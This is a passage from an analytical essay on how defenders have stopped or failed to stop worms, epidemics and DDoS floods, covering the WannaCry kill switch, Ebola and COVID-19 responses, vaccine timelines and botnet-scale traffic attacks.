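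The NHS's emergency response lasted a week. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions per day at infected hospitals that week, although total activity across all trusts did not differ significantly from normal.

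The switch also did not fix the flaw in Windows, but it gave people time to do so, and having more defenders clearly helped with that work. NHS staff worked through the weekend to prevent a new wave when offices opened on Monday. By Sunday evening, 44% of family doctors' practices had installed the patch. Microsoft also released a patch for old, unsupported versions of Windows.

Others didn't use the time. When the program exited, the machine showed no sign of trouble, so its owner had little reason to hurry. Two weeks later, Kryptos Logic saw thousands of companies that still hadn't protected themselves. In June, the sinkhole received about 275,000 requests in two days from a hospital on the US east coast, and the hospital was probably unaware of the problem.

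Patching didn't always end the trouble, either. A machine infected before its owner installed the patch could still attack other machines afterwards.

### Altered versions

Hutchins had warned that the attackers could remove the domain check and try again. Within two days, people who were probably not the program's original authors began altering it. On Sunday 14 May, a version appeared with two letters of the domain name changed. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, got a copy, found the new name in less than a minute and registered it. Suiche reports in *WannaCry — New Variants Detected!* (2017) that this stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the new version. Kaspersky knew of only three victims. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that its researchers registered another version's domain the next day, when that domain was receiving about one connection per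 second.

A more worrying version, also from 14 May, had no working check. It could spread, but the compressed file containing its encryption program was corrupt, so it couldn't encrypt anything. Suiche expected the attackers to fix this soon, but no fixed version seems to have spread widely.

That broken version spread widely. Between October and December 2018, Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers with WannaCry, involving 12,481 different files. The original appeared only 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for nearly 98% of the attempts. All of them bypassed the kill switch and had a corrupt encryption file. The most common, which accounted for 29% of the attempts, was the same file that researchers had found two days after the outbreak.

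Mackenzie suggests that these versions lasted because no switch stopped them from spreading and they did nothing an owner would notice. They also gave some protection against the original, which skips machines that already carry a copy of WannaCry. The switch was still needed in June 2019, when it prevented about 60 million attempts to start the encryption, according to Jamie Hankins, who had helped to register the domain.

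The corrupt file was therefore a second piece of luck, perhaps as important as the first. Several of the alterations changed only a few bytes. Someone who bypassed the check and left the encryption intact would have had a worm that nobody could stop by registering a domain. It would have infected fewer machines than the original, because many networks had installed the patch or blocked the file-sharing service by then, but according to Sophos's figures, a great many machines were still vulnerable more than a year later.

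### Estimates of the harm avoided

Kryptos Logic estimated that the first few hours cost billions of dollars, and thought the total could easily have reached tens of billions without the kill switch. It based this partly on the sinkhole data, in which at least 250 organizations with a market value above $1 billion had each made more than 1,000 requests.

Such figures probably overstate how far the worm would have gone. If WannaCry had encrypted a machine, its owner would have disconnected it and perhaps patched the others. With the kill switch on, the same machine could be infected repeatedly without anyone noticing, and each infection added to the total of blocked attempts. Kryptos Logic also had an interest in reporting a large number.

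CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, has estimated losses from worse versions of the attack. According to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Convergence 2025*, losses might have been $9 to $14 billion if Microsoft had not known about the flaw beforehand, and $28 to $41 billion if the attackers had also been more skilled. But those scenarios change other conditions besides the kill switch, so they can't be used to calculate how much the switch alone reduced losses.

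The worm was still infecting new computers quickly when Hutchins registered the domain, and many large organizations that it reached later lost nothing. This supports the claim that the kill switch prevented a lot of harm, regardless of these totals.

### How three other outbreaks ended

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It exploited flaws in common network programs and guessed weak passwords. Morris had tried to limit the number of copies on each machine but set the limit badly, so copies piled up until machines became unusable, which made the worm easy to notice. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and sent out fixes within about a day, but each site had to install them, and some had disconnected from the network that carried the instructions. A friend of Morris had posted an anonymous message the night of the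 release explaining how to stop the worm, but network congestion delayed it until it was too late.

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside company networks using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. The passwords let it take over machines that had been patched against EternalBlue. It displayed a ransom note, but victims had no real way to get their files back. Kryptos Logic lists losses of at least $300 million at the courier company FedEx, $200 to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, and $135 million in revenue at the drug company Merck.

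Researchers found a weakness in NotPetya on the first day too. Before doing damage, it checked for a file with a particular name in the Windows folder and exited if the file was there. Administrators could protect a machine by creating that file, but they had to do so on every machine before NotPetya arrived. By the time the advice was out, NotPetya had wrecked many of the networks it could reach. It stopped mostly because it spread inside connected networks instead of searching the whole internet, and so ran out of machines to infect.

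Defenders took less than a day to find a weakness in each of the two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. One person could use WannaCry's weakness on everyone's behalf, while using NotPetya's would have required thousands of administrators to act within about an hour.

The Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 and spread through npm, a public registry where programmers download packages of shared JavaScript code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys. It used any npm account key it found to publish infected versions of the programmer's other packages. It infected more than 500 packages. GitHub, the company that runs npm, removed them and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. A new version got past these measures in November and infected hundreds more.

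| Outbreak | Main thing that ended or limited it | Where people had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Software fixes and disconnection | At every site |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Registering a domain | In one place |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Lack of further machines within reach | On every machine, to use the protective file |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Removing infected packages | At one registry, and then for every stolen password |

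Shai-Hulud could spread only through a service that GitHub controlled, so the company didn't need to find a hidden flaw in the worm. This advantage is more dependable than a kill switch, because an attacker can't remove it by editing the code. But removing a package didn't invalidate stolen passwords, and the attacker could use them until each affected programmer replaced their own.

### Rescue stories and forgotten outbreaks

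Among the outbreaks covered so far, WannaCry is the only one in which a hidden weakness in the worm stopped most of the harm while it was still spreading quickly. Slammer and Code Red had both infected most of the machines they could reach before defenders could stop them. WannaCry therefore doesn't show that enough defenders will always find a way to stop an attack.

These outbreaks are all famous, which makes them a poor sample of outbreaks in general. Suppose a kill switch ends five of every 100 serious outbreaks, and people retell each rescue ten times as often as each slow clean-up. About a third of the stories they hear will then involve a rescue, although only 5% of outbreaks ended that way.

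There is also a bias in the other direction, because a worm that defenders stop after ten machines probably never gets a name. Few people remember the altered version that Suiche stopped on 14 May, and hardly anybody outside the field has heard of the thousands of domains that Hutchins registered before WannaCry. Such routine work may prevent more harm than the famous rescues do, but outbreaks that never became large are hard to count. WannaCry would surely have been famous without the rescue, perhaps more so.

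For the search model, WannaCry is some evidence of how quickly defenders find a shared weakness if one exists. The weakness was at the start of a program that several teams could run, and one team triggered it within about seven hours of the first domain requests that Talos recorded. Defenders also found NotPetya's weakness in less than a day. But this evidence is selective, because a worm whose weakness nobody finds looks the same as a worm without one.

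WannaCry is a single case, so it is very weak evidence about whether future worms will have a weakness that defenders can use. Its creators included the kill switch by mistake or for their own reasons, and other people removed it within two days. Attackers have also had years to learn from the outbreak. Defenders would be unwise to count on another kill switch in the next worm, however many researchers are ready to look for one.

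The more ordinary parts of the WannaCry response are easier to rely on than a kill switch. In May 2017, researchers shared samples, large companies lent server capacity, public agencies warned victims, and thousands of administrators installed a patch over a weekend. The kill switch gave them time to do this. Most of that work would also be useful in an outbreak with no kill switch, but only if the worm is slow enough for people to finish it.

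## Epidemics and the capacity to respond

No single action can stop an epidemic everywhere at once. Health workers have to find and isolate patients, tracers have to find the people those patients met, laboratories have to test samples, and factories have to make vaccines. Each group can do only so much in a day, so past epidemics show fairly directly when having more defenders changed the outcome. Nearly all of these epidemics began naturally, but once a disease is spreading, a nurse's work is much the same whether or not somebody released it.

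Three epidemics since 2000 ended very differently:

| | SARS, 2002–2003 | Ebola in West Africa, 2013–2016 | COVID-19, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | About 8,100 | About 28,600 | More than 770 million |
| Reported deaths | Fewer than 800 | About 11,300 | More than 7 million |
| Early doubling time | About 5 days | 16 to 30 days, depending on the country | About 3 days |
| First known case to international alarm | 4 months | 8 months | 2 months |
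| When patients infect others | Mostly in the second week of illness | After symptoms begin, and after death | Often before symptoms begin |

The SARS doubling time assumes that each patient infected three others and that about eight days passed between one case and the next. SARS spread at least three times as fast as Ebola but caused fewer than a third as many cases. Based on doubling time alone, Ebola should have been the easiest of the three to stop.

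### When patients become infectious

SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002 and reached about 30 countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it contained on 5 July 2003, less than four months after issuing a global alert. Health workers had no vaccine or proven drug, so they relied on isolating patients and quarantining their contacts.

*Avian Influenza*, a review of the threat from bird flu, says this worked mainly because people with SARS were not contagious before they had symptoms, whereas people with influenza are. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19 for the same reason.

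After SARS, Christophe Fraser and colleagues worked out what makes an outbreak controllable without vaccines or drugs. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* lists the three quantities they settled on: the basic reproduction number R₀, the average time between one infection and the next, and the share of infections that happen before symptoms. Call that share θ, and suppose that health workers isolate a share ε of patients as soon as symptoms begin. The reproduction number is then

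R = R₀(1 − ε(1 − θ))

For SARS, R₀ was about 3 and θ was close to zero, so promptly isolating slightly more than two thirds of patients was enough. For a disease with the same R₀ and a θ of 40%, within the range of early estimates for COVID-19, isolating every patient at the first symptom still leaves R at 1.2, so the outbreak keeps growing however many isolation beds there are.

Each addition of the same kind of staff also helps less than the one before. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that as hospitals isolate people with symptoms more effectively, a growing share of infections comes from people with few symptoms. In the example above, if health workers isolate 80% of patients, 77% of the remaining infections happen before symptoms appear.

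Contact tracing can reach people before they feel ill, but it has to be fast. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a simulation in which tracing and isolation stopped a disease with an R₀ above 2.5 only if less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* reports that tracing worked against smallpox and SARS but failed against foot-and-mouth disease on British farms.

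Another advantage for defenders against SARS was that patients were most infectious in their second week of illness, when many were already in hospital. About a fifth of all recorded cases were health workers, so masks, gowns and isolation rooms in a limited number of hospitals could stop much of the spread. Beijing built a 1,000-bed SARS hospital in about a week, but new cases in the city were already near their peak when it opened, so its effect on the outbreak is unclear.

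### Treatment beds in West Africa

Ebola patients don't infect others before they have symptoms, so isolation could work in West Africa, and eventually it did. But the virus had spread for about three months before a laboratory identified it in March 2014. According to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), another 138 days passed between the first report to WHO and the declaration of an international emergency.

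By early September 2014, WHO estimated that the county around Monrovia, Liberia's capital, needed 1,000 treatment beds, but it had 240. New centers filled as soon as they opened, and the patients they turned away went home, where they could infect their families. The shortage of beds therefore produced more patients, much as a shortage of tests does in the model by Scarselli and colleagues.

The American military built 11 treatment centers in Liberia, and nine of them never treated an Ebola patient. Cases had fallen before they opened, partly because people had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. The planners had no good option. If cases double every 24 days and a center takes two months to build, planners have to order almost six times as many beds as they need that day. If growth stops before the center opens, most of the beds stay empty.

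In neighboring Sierra Leone, extra Ebola beds opened in time to prevent many cases. Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the beds had prevented about 57,000 cases by that February, and that opening them a month earlier would have prevented 12,500 more. The first figure is four times the number of cases the country reported, and it depends on how far the disease would have spread without the beds. It may be too high, because frightened people would probably have become more careful.

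Ebola also reached Nigeria in July 2014, when an infected traveler flew into Lagos, but the country stopped it after 20 cases. Officials followed about 900 contacts, or about 45 for each case, and made some 18,500 visits. Nigeria could do this because its outbreak started with one patient. At the same rate, a thousand patients would have meant following 45,000 people.

### COVID-19 and the limits of tracing

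In February 2020, Public Health England told the British government's scientific advisers that it could cope with about five new COVID-19 cases a week, which meant isolating 800 contacts. It thought it might be able to raise this to 50 cases and 8,000 contacts. In simulations by Overton and colleagues, that tenfold increase gained only about nine days. Britain stopped contact tracing in the community on 12 March.

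England later built a far larger service, with a budget of £37 billion over two years. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2021 that there was still no clear evidence of how much it had reduced infections. By then the country had been through a winter with tens of thousands of new cases a day. Tracers often reached people late, and many of those they reached didn't stay at home.

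A few places did much better. Taiwan went 253 days in 2020 without a locally acquired case and recorded seven deaths that year. New Zealand went 102 days with no known community spread, and returned to having none after several later outbreaks.

The main difference was that Taiwan and New Zealand made nearly all arriving travelers quarantine, so their tracers faced only a handful of cases at a time. The number of tracers mattered less. Screening travelers instead would have missed many infections, since two modeling studies in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* suggest that it catches only 34% to 54% of cases. Being islands helped both countries, but it doesn't fully explain the difference, because Britain is also an island.

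Holding the disease down was useful because vaccines were coming. By the time contact tracing could no longer contain the more contagious variants in both places, most adults had already received a vaccine.

### Ebola in 2026

The biggest current test of response capacity is an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), caused by Bundibugyo virus. The DRC had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). The only larger Ebola epidemic was the one in West Africa, caused by the related Zaire species.

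The response began late because nobody knew about the outbreak. The first patient on record fell ill on 24 April, and a laboratory detected the virus on 14 May (Akem and Oben, 2026, *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*). But *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the virus had passed from an animal to a person weeks or months earlier, probably in January or February. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of cases by 27 May at between 280 and 2,520.

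Mooring and colleagues, who work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), simulated what would happen if health workers began isolating patients on 24 May. The true number of deaths by then was uncertain, so they tried several values. The chance of at least 10,000 cases within three months was:

| Share of patients isolated | If 50 people had died by 24 May | If 200 had died |
|---|---|---|
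| 20% | 85% | – |
| 70% | 6% | 42% |

The outbreak with 200 deaths had started about three weeks earlier than the one with 50. With the same isolation effort, those three weeks made a very large outbreak seven times as likely. Mooring and colleagues found no sign that the virus was unusually contagious, and they attribute the danger mainly to the outbreak's size when laboratories confirmed it.

Bundibugyo virus had looked controllable in its first known outbreak. De Padua and Akhmetzhanov (2026), in *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007*, estimate that each case caused an average of 1.55 others until control measures brought the number below one. Preventing slightly more than a third of infections would have been enough to stop the outbreak from growing.

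The capacity to respond to Ebola in DR Congo grew in 2026. After a month there were 400 beds and four laboratories, two of which could together test nearly 1,000 samples a day. A WHO official still rated the response three or four out of ten, allAfrica's *Ebola in DR Congo* (2026) reports. In September, a treatment center in Butembo, a city of two million, had all 29 of its beds full, according to Polity's *Moving target* (2026).

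A worse problem was that responders couldn't reach many patients. Xinhua's *Ebola cases top 11,000 at 6-month mark, challenges remain* (2026) reports that in November, tracers had already identified only about 11% of new cases as contacts, against a target of 95%. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 452 of 720 deaths in three weeks happened outside treatment centers. WHO had also verified 81 attacks on health care. One armed attack interrupted the monitoring of more than 1,000 contacts, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026).

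If each of about 450 new cases a week had 45 contacts, as in Nigeria in 2014, tracers would have had to follow some 60,000 people at a time, since each contact is usually followed for 21 days. More tracers would help, except in villages they can't safely enter.

The figures can also make a response look more successful than it is. In *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) found that the doubling time of confirmed cases lengthened from about four days in late May to 29 days in mid-July. Their two projections from this slowdown gave totals of about 2,400 and 3,500 cases by January 2027. Assuming instead that cases would keep arriving at the early July rate gave 10,839, and the actual total had passed that by 10 November. Mwenebitu and colleagues had warned that they couldn't tell why growth was slowing, and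 that changes in testing and reporting were among the possible reasons.

In the three weeks to 7 November, the DRC reported 1,472 cases, up from 1,388 in the previous three weeks. Each case was therefore causing about one more, and modest extra capacity can make the most difference at that point. If the extra capacity reduced the reproduction number from 1 to 0.8, new cases would halve about every six weeks. If the response weakened by a similar amount, the epidemic would start growing exponentially again.

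Uganda confirmed its first case of the same virus in the same week of May and ended its outbreak with 21 infections and two deaths. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that an isolation unit in Kampala began admitting people within six hours, and surveillance teams went to 37 high-risk districts the same day. Kenya, where the virus arrived in October, had nine cases.

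None of these countries had a vaccine. The comparison isn't a fair test of their health services, since most of Uganda's cases came from across the border and its responders didn't have to work in a war. Still, Uganda surely had fewer responders in total than the DRC, but it had many more per case from the first day.

### The Guinea ring-vaccination trial

A 2015 trial in Guinea tested the vaccine rVSV-ZEBOV, now sold as Ervebo, against the Zaire species of Ebola. It is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on stopping an outbreak after it has begun.

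When a new patient tested positive, a team listed that person's contacts and the contacts of those contacts. These people, usually 80 to 100 of them, formed a ring. The researchers randomly assigned each ring to be offered the vaccine either immediately or 21 days later. *The ring vaccination trial* explains that they ruled out a placebo because of concerns about leaving vulnerable people unprotected when a potentially effective vaccine was available.

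The trial randomly assigned 51 rings, with 4,539 people, to immediate offers of vaccination and 47 rings, with 4,557 people, to delayed offers. Not everyone was eligible or agreed, so teams immediately vaccinated 2,119 people in the first group.

Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, counted cases from ten days after randomization, because some people had caught the virus before the team arrived and the vaccine takes time to work. In that period, 16 people in the rings that had to wait for the vaccine fell ill, but nobody who received it immediately did. The estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 100%.

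Other Ebola vaccine trials had the same aim but started as the epidemic was fading. *Development of Pandemic Vaccines* notes that only the Guinea trial had enough cases to measure protection. Forming rings around new patients helped because it put the vaccine where the remaining risk was.

Critics have raised several problems with the result:

- The 16 cases came from only seven rings. If the vaccine did nothing, all seven would still have fallen in the delayed group about once in 220 trials. That is reasonably strong evidence of some effect, but not of a perfect one.
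- The main comparison set people who had accepted the vaccine against everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including those who would have refused. People who accept a vaccine may also be more careful in other ways.
- Everyone knew which rings had received the vaccine, and this may have changed how people behaved.
- The researchers stopped randomizing early because the interim results looked so good, and trials that stop early tend to overstate benefits.

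The evidence is weaker when whole rings are compared, including people without the vaccine. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access* gives an interim estimate of 75%, with an interval from −7% to 94%, so the strategy may have had no effect. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2017 that the vaccine probably gave some protection but that nobody could say how much. A later study of an outbreak in the DRC from 2018 to 2020 estimated that the same vaccine was 84% effective.

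The trial used fewer than 6,000 doses in a country of about 12 million people. Ring vaccination needs few doses because tracers find the people most at risk, so it fails when they can't find them. When Ebola reappeared in Guinea in 2016, teams vaccinated about 1,500 people in four rings, and none of them caught it. During the 2018 to 2020 outbreak in a region with armed conflict, health workers vaccinated more than 300,000 people, but there were almost 3,500 cases.

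The current trial in the DRC, Tumaini, also enrolls contacts of confirmed patients. If 11% of new cases are known contacts, even a perfect vaccine given immediately to every known contact would directly prevent only about 11% of cases. Vaccinating those contacts' own contacts would prevent more, but only if tracers can find them.

### One design, billions of doses

A vaccine is the closest thing in medicine to a shared fix like the WannaCry domain, because one successful design can protect everyone and other factories can copy it. But Hutchins had to register his domain only once, whereas people have to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine.

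Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. On 9 November, Pfizer and BioNTech announced the first results showing that a vaccine worked. Britain authorized that vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared.

More designers would hardly have shortened COVID-19 vaccine development, because design took so little of the time, but more trial volunteers might have. The Pfizer trial gave about 44,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo and waited until enough of them caught COVID-19 to compare the groups. Twice as many volunteers would have produced those cases in roughly half the time, although American regulators also wanted two months of safety data. Testing a vaccine also depends on the disease continuing to spread, so defenders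 who control an outbreak by other means make the vaccine harder to test, as happened with Ebola in 2015.

Estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines saved 14.4 million lives in their first year of use, based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated only 2.5 million up to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million, largely because they assumed that the virus was less deadly and that the vaccines protected less well. Even the lowest figure is more than a million lives, though both estimates depend on guesses about what would have happened without vaccines.

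Delivering vaccines to poor countries took longer than designing them. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had met the target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. The plan came largely from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

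How much 100 days would help depends on how fast the disease grows. If nothing slows it down, one case becomes:

| Doubling time | Cases after 100 days |
|---|---|
| 20 days | 32 |
| 5 days | About 1 million |
| 3 days | More than the world's population |

A vaccine developed within 100 days helps against a disease like early COVID-19 only if contact tracers, closed borders or changes in behavior hold the disease back first. There are usually many cases already when the 100 days begin.

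Bundibugyo Ebola has been a hard test of the mission in 2026. Researchers had concentrated on the Zaire species because Bundibugyo outbreaks were rare, as Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains. Even so, CEPI funded three vaccine projects within two weeks, and the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of one vaccine for its first trials. According to Lurie and Kelland, the first volunteers received a dose 80 days after the first reported case. Reaching that point took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic, although work on a vaccine had already begun.

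On day 100 of the outbreak, there was still no approved vaccine for Bundibugyo ebolavirus, and the DRC had more than 5,500 confirmed cases, according to allAfrica's *100 Days of Ebola and the Race to Stop the Spread* (2026). The Tumaini trial began in October by testing whether Ervebo also protects against Bundibugyo. On 30 November, 199 days after the DRC declared the outbreak, researchers added the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo to the trial. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) says the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses of it.

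Those doses could have vaccinated 50 people for every confirmed case so far, so manufacturing is not the main obstacle this time. The remaining tasks are to find out whether the vaccine works and to get it to the right people. Lurie and Kelland admit that disease surveillance and contact tracing in the DRC are far too weak to support a vaccination campaign.

They nevertheless call the 100-day goal "within reach". Both work for CEPI, which was asking for another $128 million at the time. Getting from the first volunteers to efficacy testing took another four months, and approval is still to come. On that evidence, a 100-day vaccine looks achievable only for viruses closely related to ones with a proven vaccine, and only if trial sites are ready beforehand.

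### Deliberate release

Someone who releases a disease on purpose can do so in several places at once. Starting with ten times as many cases leaves defenders 3.3 fewer doubling times in which to respond, according to the fixed-capacity equations. Defenders also have to divide their staff between places, and an isolation bed in one city is little use to a patient in another.

Natural outbreaks give some idea of the effect. *Global strategies and effectiveness for COVID-19 prevention* describes a simulation by Joel Hellewell and colleagues in which tracing and isolation were less likely to control outbreaks that began with more imported cases (5, 20 or 40). The DRC's 2026 epidemic moved while responders were working on it. In the three weeks to 7 November, cases fell in Ituri, where it began, but rose by 31% in North Kivu.

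When an infection takes a long time to cause symptoms, health officials learn of the outbreak later. In 2026, 13 people on the cruise ship MV Hondius caught Andes virus, a rodent virus that sometimes passes between people, and three of them died. According to *Cruise Ship-Associated Andes Virus Cluster aboard MV Hondius, 2026* (2026), the nine patients with a known date of first symptoms fell ill an average of 25 days after boarding. Health officials had a passenger list to work from, but if people had caught the virus at a railway station, most of them would have been impossible to trace by the time symptoms appeared.

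A long delay between infection and symptoms can help defenders if people aren't infectious during it. Smallpox takes about 12 days to cause symptoms, and vaccination within a few days of exposure can still prevent the disease. Tracers therefore had time to find and vaccinate contacts. This strategy, called ring vaccination, helped eradicate smallpox.

### Masks and clean air

Testing and vaccination can't begin until somebody identifies the agent, but masks, filters and fresh air work to some degree against anything that spreads through the air, so people can use them before then.

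Suppose everyone wears a mask that blocks half of the infectious particles, both on the way out and on the way in. Only a quarter get through, and an R₀ of 3 falls to about 0.75. That would end the outbreak, but it assumes people wear masks whenever they could infect one another, including at home and at dinner. If masks cover only 60% of those occasions, the reproduction number is 1.65, so the disease still spreads, but more slowly.

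Trials of masks show smaller effects, mostly because it is hard to persuade people to wear them. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, a campaign raised mask use from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. A 2023 Cochrane review of such trials found no clear benefit from promoting masks to the public. This is weak evidence about how well good masks work when people wear them, but it is fairly strong evidence against relying on a campaign that starts after an outbreak has begun.

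Cleaner indoor air requires less effort from people. In a well-mixed room, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the steady concentration of virus from an infected person, whether the air is brought in from outside, filtered or treated with germicidal lamps. The equipment works even before anyone knows an attack has happened. It does little to prevent infection between two people talking face to face, and nothing against a disease like Ebola, which spreads through contact with body fluids.

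Both defenses depend on what people bought beforehand. Early in 2020, the US national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought the country might need in a severe pandemic.

### Does biology favor attackers?

Amodei thinks it does, and Bostrom assumes it in his bio-doom case. The number of capable attackers may also be rising. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

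The balance between an epidemic and its defenders depends on what the defenders have ready. Societies choose how many isolation beds, trained contact tracers, trial sites and air filters to keep, and a disease that would overwhelm an unprepared country may die out in a prepared one. Uganda's experience in 2026 supports this, as do Taiwan's and New Zealand's in 2020.

Those successes are limited evidence, however. Uganda faced Ebola, which spreads slowly and which patients pass on only once they are ill, and the country had dealt with eight earlier outbreaks. Taiwan and New Zealand faced a disease that spreads fast, but could close their borders before many cases arrived. Stopping such a disease once it is spreading in several cities is possible but much harder. China brought local spread of COVID-19 close to zero by the spring of 2020, after the virus had reached many of its cities, but did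 so by severely restricting the movements of hundreds of millions of people. Against most countries, an attacker who released a fast-spreading disease in several cities at once would probably have the advantage at present. Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would not remove that advantage by itself, because cases can double dozens of times in that period. Cleaner air and stockpiled masks would help more, since they slow the spread from the first day.

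The main difficulty with this kind of preparation is paying for it year after year. Most of the equipment would sit unused, like the empty treatment centers in Liberia, and nobody can point to the epidemics it prevented.

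## Records of attacks that need continuing effort

A flood of junk traffic can keep a website offline only while the attacker's machines keep sending, so it is a simple test of whether defenders can overwhelm an attacker who has to keep working. Large internet companies buy spare capacity every year because customers would leave if a flood took their websites offline, whereas health ministries struggle to pay for empty hospital beds. Intrusions, networks of captured machines and shootings are harder tests because the defenders are mostly people, who need time to arrive.

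### Floods of junk traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of machines send junk data to one target until its connection is full. In 2016, a flood of 0.62 trillion bits per second (0.62 Tbps) kept the journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for nearly four days. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that a flood ten times larger hit the same site in May 2025, and that Project Shield, Google's free protection service, handled it. The service gave Krebs access to capacity he could not have bought himself.

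Cloudflare, a company that protects more than a fifth of the web, absorbs floods of traffic by spreading them across its data centers. The data centers all announce the same internet address, and routers deliver each packet to the nearest one, a method called anycast. Captured machines in Brazil therefore flood data centers near Brazil, while visitors in Europe still reach a data center near them. *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) describes a 7.3 Tbps flood that came from 122,145 addresses in 161 countries. Cloudflare's systems dealt with it in 477 data centers, an average of about 0.015 Tbps each.

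The junk packets in a flood usually have something in common, such as the same values in their headers. Each of the defenders' servers samples the incoming packets, looks for such a pattern, drops the packets that match it, and sends the pattern to the other servers. Defenders have to repeat this search for each new flood.

Many of the largest traffic floods of 2025 came from a botnet called Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf, which captured home routers, cameras and television boxes. KrebsOnSecurity estimates Aisuru's size at 300,000 machines, and Cloudflare (2025) estimates it at one to four million.

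| Target | Peak size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KrebsOnSecurity, May 2025 | 6.35 Tbps | Google absorbed it |
| A hosting company, May 2025 | 7.3 Tbps | Cloudflare absorbed it |
| TCPShield, October 2025 | More than 15 Tbps | TCPShield lost one of its network providers |
| A Microsoft customer, October 2025 | 15.72 Tbps | Microsoft absorbed it |
| A Cloudflare customer, late 2025 | 31.4 Tbps | Cloudflare absorbed it |

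The flood against Microsoft came from 500,000 addresses, according to Techzine's *Aisuru botnet breaks DDoS record with 31.4 Tbps attack*. Each address sent about 31 million bits per second on average, which many home connections can do. Techzine dates the 31.4 Tbps record to 19 December, but The Hacker News (2026) puts it in November. November is more likely, because the floods in the December campaign peaked at 24 Tbps.

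Cloudflare's total capacity was far larger than any of these floods. *Cyber Threat Landscape* (Voci, 2026) puts it at 449 Tbps in early 2026, and Cloudflare's *500 Tbps of capacity* (2026) reports that it had passed 500 Tbps by April, about 16 times the record flood of 31.4 Tbps. But that total covers all of the company's external connections in more than 330 cities, an average of only about 1.5 Tbps per city, and ordinary traffic uses some of it. A flood of record size that arrived in one city would probably overwhelm the connections there, so the defense works partly because the attacker's machines are spread around the world.

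Other defenders have much less spare capacity. Netscout, another protection company, doubled its capacity to 33 Tbps in July 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*). That is just above the size of the record flood, and before then the company had about half the capacity it would have needed to handle one that large.

TCPShield, which protects more than 50,000 Minecraft servers, did worse. Aisuru briefly knocked it offline in September 2025, along with several other game hosts. After the October flood, its network provider OVH told TCPShield that it was no longer welcome as a customer, because the attacks had been congesting OVH's connections in Miami for weeks. A veteran of the business told KrebsOnSecurity that having enough capacity now costs at least a million dollars a month.

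Smaller targets need help against much smaller floods. Cloudflare (2026) estimates that 0.0001 Tbps can overwhelm a server or website, and that 0.1 Tbps can knock most unprotected data centers offline. Cloudflare protects every service on its network at no extra charge, so a small site that joins before an attack can have many defenders.

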